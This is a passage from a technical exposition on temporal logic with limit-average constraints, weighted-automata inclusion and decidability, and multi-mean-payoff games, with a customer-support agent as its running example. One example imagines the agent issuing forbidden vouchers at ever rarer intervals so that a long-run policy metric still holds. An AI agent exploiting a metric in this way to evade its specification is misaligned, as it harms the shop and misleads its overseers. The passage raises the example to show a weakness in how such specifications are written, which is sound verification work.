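4. Divide the product into *strongly connected components*, which are maximal sets of pairs in which every pair can reach every other.
5. For each reachable component that contains an accepting pair, check whether some run inside it meets the limit-average conditions.

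It is enough to consider each component separately, because every infinite run eventually enters one that it never leaves. The steps before that don't affect the limit averages or which pairs occur infinitely often.

For example, a run violates the shorter requirement GF review → LimInfAvg(ok) ≥ 0.95 if it has infinitely many reviews and LimInfAvg(ok) < 0.95. The automaton for GF review needs two states, which record whether the previous step was a review. The agent can reach five of the eight pairs in the product, and these form a single component. Its accepting pair is the answer that directly follows a review.

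Inside this component, the agent can hand out vouchers forever after one review and one answer, which gives LimInfAvg(ok) = 0, the worst possible value. But this run has only one review, so it does not violate the requirement. The remaining step is to combine the results of the component check and the accepting pair in one run.

Adding increasingly rare detours solves this. After the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th, 16th voucher and so on, the agent goes through a review, an answer and another voucher before it continues. There are infinitely many doublings, so reviews recur forever. After 1,024 of the original vouchers, the agent has made 11 detours, and 24 of its 1,059 steps (2.3 per cent) were within policy. After 1,048,576 of them, it has made 21 detours, and the share has fallen to 0.004 per cent. Both limit averages of *ok* are still 0, so the agent violates the requirement.

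In general, suppose every value of v lies between −c and c and each detour has k steps. By step n of the original run, the agent has made at most log₂ n + 1 detours, which add at most d = k(log₂ n + 1) steps. These steps change the running average by at most 2cd/n, which tends to 0. Boker and colleagues insert the detours exactly at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In some runs the agent would have to wait until it next visits a state on the detour, but waiting never increases the number of detours made by a given step.

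The same construction shows why the automaton is necessary. Alur, Degorre and colleagues (2009) proved in *On Omega-Languages Defined by Mean-Payoff Conditions* that conditions on averages alone cannot express "infinitely often", because a run with increasingly rare reviews can have the same averages as a run without any. Finite automata cannot express that a proportion tends to zero, but LTLlim can express both properties.

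### The averages as a moving point

The component check in the last step of the algorithm also comes from Alur and colleagues, and it is geometric. With d variables, the running averages after n steps are the coordinates of a point in d-dimensional space (the plane when d = 2). Each step moves this point by a distance of at most Δ/n, where Δ depends only on the numbers in the structure, so the moves become arbitrarily small as n grows.

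A limit average depends on the *accumulation points*, the positions that this point comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often. If the running averages converge, there is only one accumulation point. Otherwise there are more, and Alur and colleagues showed that they form a closed, bounded and connected set. LimInfAvg(v) is the smallest v-coordinate in this set, and LimSupAvg(v) is the largest.

The cycles of the component determine which sets of accumulation points are possible. Any long path consists of simple cycles, which visit no state twice before they close, and a short remainder. Its average is therefore close to a weighted mean of the cycles' averages. These weighted means form the *convex hull* of the cycles' averages, the smallest convex set that contains them all. Conversely, for every non-empty, closed and connected set inside the hull, some run has exactly this set of accumulation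 points. Repeating different cycles moves the run's average towards one part of the set after another.

Each limit-average condition is now a condition on a set of points:

| Condition on the run | Condition on the accumulation points |
|---|---|
| LimInfAvg(v) ≥ c | all have v ≥ c |
| LimSupAvg(v) < c | all have v < c |
| LimSupAvg(v) ≥ c | at least one has v ≥ c |
| LimInfAvg(v) < c | at least one has v < c |

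The algorithm first removes every part of the hull that violates an "all" condition, which leaves a convex set. It then checks that this set is not empty and contains a suitable point for each "at least one" condition. If so, the convex hull of the chosen points is connected and meets all the conditions, and some run has it as its set of accumulation points. If not, no run in the component meets the conditions.

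In their correctness proof, Alur and colleagues refer to the hull of the values on single transitions, which is too large. For example, the support agent gains 3 credits at a review, but an answer always follows, so no cycle has an average credit above 1. An earlier remark in their paper gives the correct set, the hull of the averages of simple cycles.

### Two loops

A component with two states can show the difference between lower and upper limit averages. In the first state x = 1 and y = 0, and in the second x = 0 and y = 1. Each state has an arrow to itself and an arrow to the other. The two loops have averages (1, 0) and (0, 1), and alternating between the states gives (1/2, 1/2), so the hull is the segment between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

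Suppose a run stays in the first state for 1 step, in the second for 2, in the first again for 6, then in the second for 24, and so on, with blocks of length 1!, 2!, 3!, 4!, …

| Block | Length | State | Avg(x) at the end | Avg(y) at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | first | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | second | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 6 | first | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 24 | second | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 120 | first | 0.83 | 0.17 |
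| 6 | 720 | second | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 5,040 | first | 0.87 | 0.13 |

Each new block is so much longer than all earlier ones together that, by the end of each block, the running average gets ever closer to that block's own average. Hence LimSupAvg(x) = LimSupAvg(y) = 1, and both lower limit averages are 0. The blocks have to grow this fast, because if each were only twice as long as the one before, the averages would swing between 1/3 and 2/3.

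The lower limit averages of x and y cannot both exceed 1/2. At every step Avg(x) + Avg(y) = 1, and for any two sequences the sum of the lower limits is at most the lower limit of the sum, so LimInfAvg(x) + LimInfAvg(y) ≤ 1 on every run. A specification with LimSupAvg ≥ 0.9 for both variables is therefore satisfiable here, but one with LimInfAvg ≥ 0.6 for both is not.

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) uses the same inequality in an example with two warehouse robots that serve two loading bays. If other traffic blocks their aisle at every opportunity, each delivery takes at least three steps and adds at most 2 to the combined service value. The combined average is then at most 2/3, so the robots cannot guarantee both bays an average above 1/3.

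A requirement that two groups of customers both receive good service in the long run should use LimInfAvg, because with LimSupAvg an agent could satisfy the requirement by neglecting each group in turn for longer and longer periods.

### Linear constraints and the cost of checking

The support agent's graph is a single component with six simple cycles:

| Cycle | Average credit | Average spend |
|---|---|---|
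| answer | −1 | 0 |
| voucher | −1 | 1 |
| review, answer | 1 | 0 |
| answer, refund | −1 | 1 |
| review, answer, refund | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| review, answer, voucher | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With credit and spend as coordinates, the hull is a quadrilateral with corners (−1, 0), (−1, 1), (1/3, 2/3) and (1, 0). Consider the requirement

LimInfAvg(credit) ≥ 0 → LimSupAvg(spend) ≤ 0.75

A run violates the requirement only if all its accumulation points have credit of at least 0 and at least one has spend above 0.75. In the part of the quadrilateral where credit is at least 0, the highest spend is exactly 0.75, at the point (0, 3/4), so the agent satisfies the requirement. With any smaller constant, the agent would violate it, since it can repeat the eight steps review, answer, refund, answer, refund, review, answer, refund forever. Each round leaves the credit unchanged and spends 6, an average of 0.75 per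 step.

If the condition on credit used LimSupAvg instead, the agent would fail. It could alternate between ever longer stretches of vouchers, which bring average spend close to 1, and ever longer stretches of review, answer and refund, which bring average credit back up to nearly 1/3.

An algorithm doesn't have to draw the hull. Velner (2011), in *The Complexity of Mean-Payoff Automaton Expression*, introduces a variable X for each simple cycle, which gives the number of rounds of that cycle per step of the run. For lower limit averages, it is enough to solve these linear constraints:

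- No X is negative.
- The sum of X times the length of the cycle, over all cycles, is 1.
- For each condition LimInfAvg(v) ≥ c, the sum of X times the total of v on the cycle is at least c.

In the example, the solution with the highest spend has X = 1/4 for the cycle (review, answer, refund) and X = 1/8 for the cycle (answer, refund). A run can follow such a solution even if the cycles have no state in common. It alternates between repeating the first cycle and repeating the second, and stays longer each time, so the share of steps spent crossing between them tends to 0.

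Upper limit averages are easier. Velner shows that if all conditions have the form LimSupAvg(v) ≥ c, the component only needs, for each condition, one cycle on which the average of v is at least c. If there are also LimInfAvg conditions, the algorithm can check each LimSupAvg condition separately, together with all the LimInfAvg conditions.

A graph can have exponentially many simple cycles, so efficient methods use one variable per arrow rather than one per cycle, as the method for EFΣ does. Within a component, however, they don't have to ensure that the arrows in use are connected, because rare detours can connect any two cycles without changing the averages.

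The component check of Alur and colleagues would make the procedure exponential in the size of the structure and doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Boker and colleagues use linear constraints instead, which gives a running time polynomial in the number of states and exponential in the length of the formula. If the algorithm generates the product piece by piece, polynomial memory is enough, so model checking for LTLlim is PSPACE-complete, as it is for plain LTL.

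### Limit averages and running averages

It is tempting to read LimInfAvg(ok) ≥ 0.95 as "from some point on, the share of actions within policy is at least 95 per cent". The two are different. Suppose the support agent begins with review, answer, voucher, voucher and then repeats a cycle of one review, 18 answers and one voucher forever. In each cycle, 19 of 20 actions are within policy, but the agent never makes up for its bad start:

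| Cycles completed | Steps | Actions within policy | Avg(ok) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 24 | 21 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 204 | 192 | 0.9412 |
| 100 | 2,004 | 1,902 | 0.9491 |
| 1,000 | 20,004 | 19,002 | 0.9499 |

From the third step on, the running average is always less than 0.95, even in the middle of a cycle, but it approaches 0.95. So LimInfAvg(ok) ≥ 0.95 is true of this run, while FG(Avg(ok) ≥ 0.95) is false.

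The two conditions can differ only when the lower limit average is exactly equal to the constant, because for every run

LimInfAvg(v) > c implies FG(Avg(v) ≥ c), which implies LimInfAvg(v) ≥ c.

This small gap separates a decidable logic from an undecidable one. In the proof with Avg(p) = 1/2, a counter value of 1 after k steps of the program moved the average away from 1/2 by only 1/(2k). A formula about running averages can detect this difference at any step, but differences that shrink to zero do not affect a limit average.

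A specification writer who wants a guarantee about the eventual running average can therefore require LimInfAvg(ok) > 0.95. This condition is slightly stricter than necessary, but it can appear in any LTL formula without making the logic undecidable. The guarantee has no deadline, so the running average may take arbitrarily long to reach 0.95.

The exact position of the threshold also matters for finite automata. In *Expressiveness and Closure Properties for Quantitative Languages*, Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2010) study deterministic automata that assign a limit average to each infinite sequence. They prove that if no sequence has a value close to the threshold, a finite automaton can recognise the sequences whose value reaches it. This follows from the geometry above, since the possible values within one component fill the whole interval between the lowest and highest cycle averages.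 If no value is near the threshold, all runs that end up in the same component are on the same side of it, and a finite automaton can keep track of the component.

This extension of LTL stays decidable by using limit averages, which ignore any finite stretch of a run and any harm whose frequency tends to zero. Suppose the support agent gives out one forbidden voucher each time its total number of steps doubles. It issues about 20 in the first million steps and 30 in the first billion, and never stops, yet LimInfAvg(ok) = 1. Alur and colleagues see this tolerance as an advantage, since their first example is a network in which the number of lost messages must be negligible. But it is a serious defect if a single event can do great damage. The specification then also needs a plain LTL formula, such as G ¬voucher, or FG ¬voucher if finitely many vouchers are acceptable.

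### Averages of temporal formulas

LTLlim can average only values that the current state determines. *A Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Constraints* (Tomita, Hiura and colleagues, 2012) removes this restriction. Its logic can average 1(φ), which is 1 at each step where the temporal formula φ holds and 0 at every other step, and it can add and multiply such numbers.

One of their examples concerns a machine that costs 4 for each step it is on, 6 to start and 5 to shut down:

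LimSupAvg( 4·1(on) + 6·1(¬on ∧ X on) + 5·1(on ∧ X ¬on) ) < 3

A machine that is on for one step in every four costs 15 per cycle, or 3.75 per step, which violates this limit. If it is on for five consecutive steps in every 20, it runs for the same share of the time but costs only 31 per cycle, or 1.55 per step.

Conditional frequencies are also expressible. For the support agent, the formula

LimInfAvg( (1(X review) − 1(¬X review)) · 1(voucher) ) > 0

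adds 1 for each voucher with a review directly after it and subtracts 1 for every other voucher. It is true only if vouchers make up a non-negligible share of the steps and, in the long run, a review directly follows more than half of them. An agent that gives out no vouchers at all has an average of 0 and fails, so a writer who wants to permit that has to use ≥ instead of >.

The logic remains decidable because an automaton can supply the extra numbers. At each step it guesses whether φ holds and verifies the guess as the run continues. The guess is part of the automaton's state, so each state of the product again has fixed numbers, and the component check works as before. An assertion about a limit average may also occur inside 1(φ), because it has one truth value for the whole run and so the split into cases removes it.

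The logic of averages by Bouyer, Markey and Matteplackel looks similar to the logic of Tomita and colleagues, but it is undecidable because its averaging "until" operator can compare counts over finite stretches of a run. In the logic of Tomita and colleagues, every average covers the rest of the infinite run.

Their extension also makes satisfiability a useful question. As they point out, the question is almost meaningless for the numeric assertions of LTLlim. Without a structure, nothing fixes the values of a numeric variable, so one can usually choose values that make an assertion true. But a formula that averages only truth values can contradict itself. For example, no run satisfies

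LimInfAvg(1(ok)) ≥ 0.95 ∧ LimInfAvg(1(voucher)) ≥ 0.1 ∧ G(voucher → ¬ok)

because the two shares would add up to more than 1. The algorithm of Tomita and colleagues finds such contradictions in exponential time, and model checking also takes exponential time. Like Velner, they use linear constraints instead of computing the hull, which keeps the time polynomial in the number of states of the automaton.

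Linear constraints can also determine how high or low a long-run average can be on runs that satisfy the rest of a specification, without a given threshold. The maximum of 3/4 for the support agent's spending is an example. Tomita and colleagues conjecture that the same method could help synthesise optimal controllers when an environment makes some of the choices.

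## Comparing weighted automata: when inclusion is undecidable

A fixed limit on long-run spending, such as the 0.75 per step in the previous section, does not vary with how much work a system has to do. A shop may want to allow its support agent more money for a hundred complaints than for ten. Checking that the agent stays within such an allowance is an inclusion problem, with one weighted automaton for the agent's spending and another for the allowance. Inclusion is decidable for ordinary finite automata. For weighted automata, decidability depends mainly on which of the two is nondeterministic, meaning it can have several runs on the same word.

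### The value of a word

On a finite word, the value of a run is the sum of the weights on its transitions. If a word has several runs, the best one determines its value. Some papers take the highest value as the best and others the lowest. With the highest, the definition is

A(w) = max { sum of the weights of r : r is an accepting run of A on w }

On infinite words, the limit average replaces the sum and the least upper bound replaces the maximum.

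Suppose that customers send the support agent questions and complaints, so that a word is a sequence of requests. The agent refunds 2 for each complaint. If the next request is a question, it may add a voucher worth 1. An automaton A with these choices gives each word the most that the agent could spend on it. Here are two possible allowances:

- B₁ allows 3 per complaint. It has one state and no choices.
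- B₂ allows either 1 per request or 2 per complaint, whichever is more in total. It chooses one of these tariffs at the start and keeps to it, so every word has two runs.

For a complaint followed by a question, A and B₁ both have the value 3 and B₂ has the value 2, so the agent exceeds B₂. It never exceeds B₁, because each voucher follows a separate complaint.

Chatterjee and colleagues apply the same kind of comparison to a motor. Their specification gives the maximum energy use for staying on, staying off and changing mode. A more detailed model also describes the motor slowing down gradually. It meets the specification because its long-run average energy use is no higher than the specification's on any sequence of commands.

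*Universality* is the special case in which one side of the comparison is a constant.

### Which automaton may have choices

An algorithm can check A against B₁ in polynomial time. It runs the two automata side by side and gives each joint step the weight of A's step minus that of B₁'s. A complaint then counts −1, a question with a voucher +1, and every other question 0. The agent exceeds its allowance exactly when some path has a positive total, which standard methods for longest and shortest paths can detect. The number of choices A has does not matter, because a single run over the allowance is a violation.

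With B₂, one path is no longer enough to show a violation, because the agent exceeds the allowance only if one of its runs costs more than each of the two runs of B₂. In general, an allowance with choices can have more and more runs as words get longer, and the agent's run must cost more than every one of them.

If the lowest run determines the value, the roles are reversed:

| Value of a word | A(w) > B(w) means that | A(w) ≤ B(w) is easy to check if |
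|---|---|---|
| highest run | some run of A is above every run of B | B is deterministic |
| lowest run | some run of B is below every run of A | A is deterministic |

In *What's Decidable About Weighted Automata?*, Almagor, Boker and Kupferman give each word the value of its lowest run, because they treat weights as quantities to minimize. They reverse the inequality and call A contained in B if A(w) ≥ B(w) for every word w. In their notation, as in the first row of the table, B must be deterministic.

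The shop wants to know the worst the agent could do, so the natural convention is to use the highest run. The model of the agent can then be as nondeterministic as needed, provided the allowance is deterministic.

### A proof with records of a run

Daniel Krob proved in 1994 that universality is undecidable for weighted automata that sum positive and negative whole numbers. His algebraic proof starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, the question of whether a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. In work first presented in 2011, Almagor and colleagues gave a more direct proof from two-counter machines, which shows that universality is undecidable even when the only weights are −1, 0 and 1.

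In this proof, the lowest run determines the value. The letters are the commands of a two-counter machine, so a word is a claimed record of what the machine did. After a test, the record states which line the machine went to. Here is a small program for which both counters start at zero:

1. x := x + 1
2. if x = 0 go to line 5, otherwise go to line 3
3. x := x − 1
4. go to line 2
5. halt

The correct record is: x+1, to 3, x−1, to 2, to 5, halt.

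The weighted automaton consists of several checkers. It chooses one at the start, and some checkers have a further choice later. The *order checker* checks that the commands follow the program and ignores the counters. Its total stays at 0 until the record reaches the halt command, which adds 1. If a command doesn't fit the program, the total stays at 0 forever, and if anything comes after the halt command, the total returns to 0.

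Each counter has two more checkers. For x, they work like this:

- The *positive checker* starts at 1, adds 1 when x rises and subtracts 1 when x falls, so its total is x + 1. Whenever the record takes a branch for x > 0, the checker may subtract 1 and freeze its total. The result is x, which is at least 1 if the branch was right and 0 if x was zero.
- The *zero checker* also starts at 1 but counts in the opposite direction, so its total is 1 − x. Whenever the record takes a branch for x = 0, it may freeze. The result is 1 if the branch was right and at most 0 if x was positive. If it never freezes early, its total at the end is also 1 − x, which reveals a record that halts with x above zero.

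The proof uses machines that empty both counters before they halt. This loses no generality, since one can always add commands that do so.

The table gives the values of all runs of the order checker and the checkers for x on four records. The checkers for y have the value 1 on all four records.

| Record | Order | Positive | Zero | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x+1, to 3, x−1, to 2, to 5, halt | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
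| x+1, to 3, x−1, halt | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x+1, to 5, halt | 1 | 2 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| x+1, to 3, x−1, to 2, to 3, x−1, to 2, to 5, halt | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0 |

The second record leaves out line 4, which only the order checker detects. The third skips to the end while x is 1. The fourth repeats the loop one time too many, which the positive checker detects if it freezes at the second "to 3", when x is already zero.

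A word therefore has value 1 if it is the correct record of a halting run, and at most 0 otherwise. Every word has value at most 0 exactly when the machine does not halt, so no algorithm can decide universality.

In the proof for LTL, the operator G made the formula test the totals at every branch of a single run. Here, each run tests at most one branch and then freezes. Taking the minimum over all runs replaces G, because one run that finds a mistake is enough to lower the value. A deterministic automaton has only one run on each word, so it would have to combine all these tests in a single total.

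Universality is the special case of inclusion where one automaton is constant, so inclusion is undecidable too, even if that automaton is deterministic and gives every word the value 0.

### Natural numbers as weights

The checkers rely on totals that can rise and fall. If all weights are natural numbers, universality becomes decidable, as Krob also proved. To check whether every word has a value below 100, an algorithm can keep a saturating counter for each state of the automaton, holding the lowest total of any run that ends there. With n states, there are at most 102ⁿ combinations of counter values, which the algorithm can search using polynomial memory.

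Inclusion remains undecidable even when all weights are natural numbers. Almagor and colleagues add 1 to every weight of the automaton in the proof, so the only weights are 0, 1 and 2. This raises the value of each word w by its length |w|. The question of whether every value is at most 0 becomes whether every value is at most |w|, which a one-state automaton can assign to each word. The correct record above has 6 letters and now has the value 7, while the third record has 3 letters and the value 3. The difference between the two automata's running totals can still rise or fall, although neither total can decrease.

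Their results for sums on finite words, with the lowest run as the value, are as follows:

| Question | Deterministic | Nondeterministic, natural weights | Nondeterministic, signed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is some value below c? | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Are all values below c? | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| Is some value exactly c? | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
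| Are all finite values exactly c? | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Do the values have an upper bound? | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |

Surprisingly, the fourth question is decidable for signed weights even though the second is not. A cycle with a negative total would produce arbitrarily low values, so an algorithm can answer no as soon as it finds one. Without such a cycle, a method from shortest-path algorithms redistributes the weights so that none is negative and every value changes by the same constant. The algorithm can then use saturating counters to answer the question.

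Let A be nondeterministic and B deterministic, where the value of a word is again the lowest value among its runs. No algorithm can decide in general whether A(w) ≤ B(w) for every word w, but one can decide whether A(w) = B(w) for every w by forming the difference A − B and answering the fourth question for it with c = 0. If both automata are nondeterministic, equality is undecidable as well.

### Limit averages and restarts

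The question stayed open longer for infinite words. In 2010, Chatterjee and colleagues still described the decidability of inclusion for nondeterministic limit-average automata as unknown. That same year, Aldric Degorre, Laurent Doyen, Raffaella Gentilini, Jean-François Raskin and Szymon Toruńczyk proved an undecidability theorem about games in which a player cannot see the current state. *Mean-payoff Automaton Expressions* points out that this theorem makes both universality and inclusion undecidable for nondeterministic limit-average automata. The theorem applies to automata because a player who sees nothing can only choose a word in advance, while the opponent chooses the run.

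A shorter proof of the same kind of result uses the records of a two-counter machine. A correct record has the value 1, which would vanish in a limit average if it occurred only once, so the word must repeat the record. Almagor and colleagues add a letter *reset*, which lets a run that has finished its check return to the start and choose a checker again. A correct record repeated n times then has the value n, and they use this to prove that no algorithm can decide whether the values of an automaton have an upper bound.

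The infinite word that repeats the six-letter record and a reset forever has an average of 1/7. If the machine never halts, every word has a run with a lower limit average of at most 0. If the word has infinitely many resets, this run uses a checker with a total of at most 0 in each round. If the resets stop, the run uses the order checker for the remaining infinite round, and the average tends to 0. So some word has a value above 0 exactly when the machine halts.

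An LTLlim formula concerns the limit averages of a given run, so a violation is a single run through a graph. A violation of universality, by contrast, is a word on which *all* runs of the automaton are above the limit, and each run can check a different part of the word.

Discounted sums divide the weight of step i by dⁱ. *Automata-Based Quantitative Reasoning* (Bansal, 2020) presents exact algorithms and working tools for inclusion when d is a whole number. For other values of d, decidability is a long-standing open problem, and Bansal gives approximate algorithms for d between 1 and 2.

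### How many runs are too many

The proof needs few runs. For a record that follows the order of the program and contains t tests, the automaton has 5 + t runs, one full run for each of the five checkers and one early freeze for each test. The first record in the table above has two tests and therefore seven runs, including those for y. An automaton is *linearly ambiguous* if its number of runs grows at most in proportion to the length of the word, and inclusion is already undecidable for such automata.

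Inclusion is decidable if the number of runs has a fixed bound k. Automata with such a bound are called *finitely ambiguous*, and B₂ is an example with k = 2. When the value is that of the highest run, an algorithm can compare A with a finitely ambiguous automaton B by following one run of A alongside all the accepting runs of B. It can check that it hasn't missed a run of B, because it only needs to count them up to k + 1. For each run of B, it keeps a running sum of the difference from A.

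For B₂ there are two such sums:

| Request and response | A minus "1 per request" | A minus "2 per complaint" |
|---|---|---|
| complaint, refund | +1 | 0 |
| question, voucher | 0 | +1 |
| question, no voucher | −1 | 0 |

The agent exceeds its allowance if some finite path ends with both sums positive, which happens after a complaint and a question with a voucher. This is an EF question about running sums, and Presburger arithmetic can express it. The number of sums is fixed, and the algorithm tests them only at the end. With linear ambiguity, the number of sums would grow with the length of the word.

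The bound can also be on the number of different values instead of the number of runs. *Decidable Weighted Expressions with Presburger Combinators* (2017) reports that inclusion and universality are decidable for *k-valued* automata, in which the accepting runs on any word have at most k different values. An algorithm can also check whether an automaton is k-valued for a given k. The functional automata of Filiot and colleagues, introduced earlier, are the case k = 1. For these, it is enough to follow any one accepting run of B on a word, since all accepting runs on that word have the same value.

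| Automaton on the critical side | Accepting runs on a word of length n | Inclusion for sums |
|---|---|---|
| deterministic | at most 1 | polynomial time |
| functional | any number, all with the same value | decidable |
| finitely ambiguous | at most k | decidable |
| linearly ambiguous | at most proportional to n | undecidable |

The "critical side" is B if the highest run determines the value and A if the lowest one does. Determinism avoids undecidability only for ordinary weighted automata, since *Nested Weighted Automata* (2015) proves that even emptiness is undecidable for some deterministic automata that can start other automata and combine their results.

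### Expressions built from deterministic automata

Deterministic automata are easy to compare but awkward for writing specifications. A large allowance is tedious to write as one automaton, and the natural ways of combining smaller ones often produce functions that deterministic automata can't express. For example, the long-run version of B₂ is the maximum of two deterministic limit-average automata, but no single deterministic automaton can compute it.

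*Mean-payoff Automaton Expressions* solves this by allowing the combinations themselves as specifications. An expression is either a deterministic limit-average automaton or the maximum, minimum or sum of two expressions. The negative of an expression is also an expression, because negation exchanges maximum and minimum and turns lower limit averages into upper limit averages of the negated weights.

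| Limit-average automata | Closed under max | min | sum | negation | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deterministic | no | no | no | yes | decidable |
| nondeterministic | yes | no | no | no | undecidable |
| expressions | yes | yes | yes | yes | decidable |

Sum and negation reduce inclusion to a search for one word, since E(w) ≤ F(w) fails for a word w exactly when E + (−F) is positive on w. Chatterjee and colleagues had noted this earlier for weighted automata in general. Emptiness is decidable for nondeterministic limit-average automata, so any method for constructing their sums and negatives would also decide inclusion, and the undecidability theorem therefore rules out such a method.

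To decide whether an expression is positive somewhere, the algorithm runs the expression's n deterministic automata side by side and determines which combinations of n values are possible. The convex hull from the previous section contains only some of these combinations. Suppose A₁ gives the lower limit average of the share of a's in a word and A₂ does the same for b's, like x and y in the example with two loops. If a word eventually repeats the same block forever, its pair of values lies on the hull, which is the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

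Other words can have lower values in both coordinates. In the two-loop example, the run with ever longer blocks gives the point (0, 0), and the possible pairs of values fill the whole triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). In general, the algorithm has to add all points whose coordinates are minima of coordinates of points in the hull. With two automata, it can take these minima for the corners alone and then form the hull, but with three this can give the wrong set.

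The extra points can determine whether a specification holds. Suppose a and b stand for serving two groups of customers, and a specification requires max(A₁, A₂) ≥ 1/2, so that at least one group receives half of the service in the long run. Every word that eventually repeats meets this requirement, but the word with growing blocks has the value 0 and violates it. A tool that looked only for repeating counterexamples, which is enough for plain LTL, would wrongly report that every word meets the requirement.

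The set of possible values also gives the *distance* between two expressions, which is the least upper bound of the difference between their values over all words. The same method can therefore show how far a system exceeds its allowance. Velner later proved that emptiness, universality, inclusion and equivalence are PSPACE-complete for these expressions, a much better complexity bound than that of the original algorithm.

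Expressions and nondeterministic automata can each define values that the other cannot. An expression combines a fixed number of deterministic automata, while a nondeterministic automaton can make a new choice at every step.

In 2024, Marek Chalupa, Thomas Henzinger and colleagues released QuAK, a tool that checks inclusion and universality for several types of weighted automata on infinite words. These include limit-average automata, although no tool can decide either problem for all nondeterministic automata of that type.

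### When can an automaton do without its choices?

A nondeterministic automaton on the critical side may still have a deterministic equivalent. Every ordinary finite automaton has one, because a deterministic automaton can track the set of states the original could be in. For sums, it would also have to store the best total for each of these states. Only the differences between the totals need to be stored, since the automaton can output the common part as it runs.

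For B₂ these differences are unbounded. After n questions, the tariff of 1 per request has reached n and the other is still at 0. If n + 1 complaints follow, the totals are 2n + 1 and 2n + 2, so the tariff that was n behind ends 1 ahead. A deterministic automaton would have to store n, so B₂ has no deterministic equivalent.

In general, an automaton has a deterministic equivalent exactly when there is a number B such that a run more than B behind the best one can never become the best. The deterministic automaton can then drop all runs that are further behind, which leaves finitely many combinations of differences to track.

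In the 1990s, Mehryar Mohri asked whether an algorithm can recognise such automata. For a long time, the answer was known only for automata with restricted ambiguity. Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald (2025) proved in *Determinization of Min-Plus Weighted Automata is Decidable* that an algorithm exists for all automata with sums in which the lowest run determines the value. Changing all signs extends the result to automata in which the highest run does.

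Their algorithm runs two searches in parallel. One goes through all deterministic automata and tests whether each equals the given automaton, which is decidable because one side is deterministic. The other looks for a finite proof that a run can fall arbitrarily far behind and still end up with the best value. Exactly one of the searches succeeds.

The difficulty was to show that such a finite proof always exists. Almagor and colleagues give a three-state example in which the usual method, finding a stretch of a word that increases the gap and repeating it, doesn't work. The gap grows along the word b a bb a bbb a …, but only because each block of b's is longer than the last. Repeating a block of five b's followed by an a never raises the gap above 5. To solve this, Almagor and colleagues introduce new letters that each stand for many repetitions of a stretch, which may itself contain such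 letters. A single word with these letters can then describe an infinite family of growing gaps.

The two searches gave no bound on the running time. Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald (2026) provide the first one in *A Complexity Bound for Determinisation of Min-Plus Weighted Automata*. They compute a number from the automaton such that if any gap exceeds it, the gaps are unbounded, so the algorithm only has to look for one gap above that number. The running time is *primitive recursive*, meaning that a program can compute a limit on it using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they start. Such a limit can still grow much faster than exponentially. The known lower bound is only PSPACE-hardness, so the exact complexity remains uncertain.

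Inclusion is still undecidable. However, an algorithm can now determine whether the automaton on the critical side has a deterministic equivalent and, if it does, construct that equivalent and complete the comparison. If there is no deterministic equivalent, the comparison may still be possible by other means. For example, B₂ has no deterministic equivalent, but it has only two runs on each word, and two running sums were enough to show that the agent exceeds it.

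## Synthesis and games with several averages

Synthesis means finding a controller that meets a specification, whereas model checking and inclusion concern existing systems. Computer scientists treat synthesis as a game between the controller and its environment. If the specification contains several long-run averages, the way "and" and "or" connect them determines whether an algorithm can find the winner.

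### The support agent against its users

In a *game on a weighted graph*, each state belongs to one of two players, and each arrow between states has a number. Whenever the play reaches a state, the player who owns it chooses which arrow to follow next. The play goes on forever.

In a small game for the support agent, a customer starts each round by asking a question or making a complaint. The agent then either handles the request or stops for a review.

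| Customer's move | Agent's move | handled | spend | credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| question | answer | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| question | review | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| complaint | refund | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| complaint | review | 0 | 0 | +3 |

With averages taken per round, the shop requires

LimInfAvg(handled) ≥ 1/2 ∧ LimSupAvg(spend) ≤ 1 ∧ LimInfAvg(credit) ≥ 0

A *strategy* is a rule that picks a player's next move from the history of the play. A strategy for the agent wins if every play that follows it meets the requirement. The customers count as an opponent, even if they aren't hostile, because the guarantee has to hold for anything they might do.

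A *memoryless* strategy looks only at the current state. All four of the agent's memoryless strategies lose to customers who only complain. If the agent always pays a refund, it spends 2 per round, and if it always calls for a review, it handles nothing. With one bit of memory, the agent can win by alternating between handling a request and stopping for a review. It then handles half of the requests, spends at most 1 per round and gains 1 credit per round on average.

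A strategy has *finite memory* if a finite automaton can read the history and choose the moves. Engineers care mostly about these strategies, because they can implement them.

### Averages joined by "and"

An algorithm can find the winner of a game with several averages if the specification is a list of lower bounds on limit averages joined by "and". The shop's upper bound on spending also fits into such a list after a change of sign. The common claim that games with several averages are undecidable is therefore an overstatement.

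Velner, Chatterjee and colleagues (2012), in *The Complexity of Multi-Mean-Payoff and Multi-Energy Games*, determined how hard these games are:

| Conditions, joined by "and" | Agent's memory | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| LimSupAvg(v) ≥ c for several v | unlimited | in NP and coNP |
| LimInfAvg(v) ≥ c for several v | unlimited | coNP-complete |
| a mixture of both | unlimited | coNP-complete |
| either kind | finite | coNP-complete |
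| either kind | none | NP-complete |

A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check quickly. Here the proof is a memoryless strategy for the customers.

The customers need only memoryless strategies because they gain nothing by varying their choices. Suppose they have two options in some state, and the agent has one plan that works if they always take the first option and another that works if they always take the second. The agent can follow the first plan after the first option and the second plan after the second, resuming each where it left off. The resulting play interleaves two plays that both meet the requirement. If both have lower limit averages of at least 0, so does the interleaving. Eryk Kopczyński proved a general theorem of this kind in 2006.

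Once the customers' choices are fixed, only the agent has choices left. We can then decide in polynomial time whether some run meets all the conditions by solving the linear constraints from the section on LTLlim.

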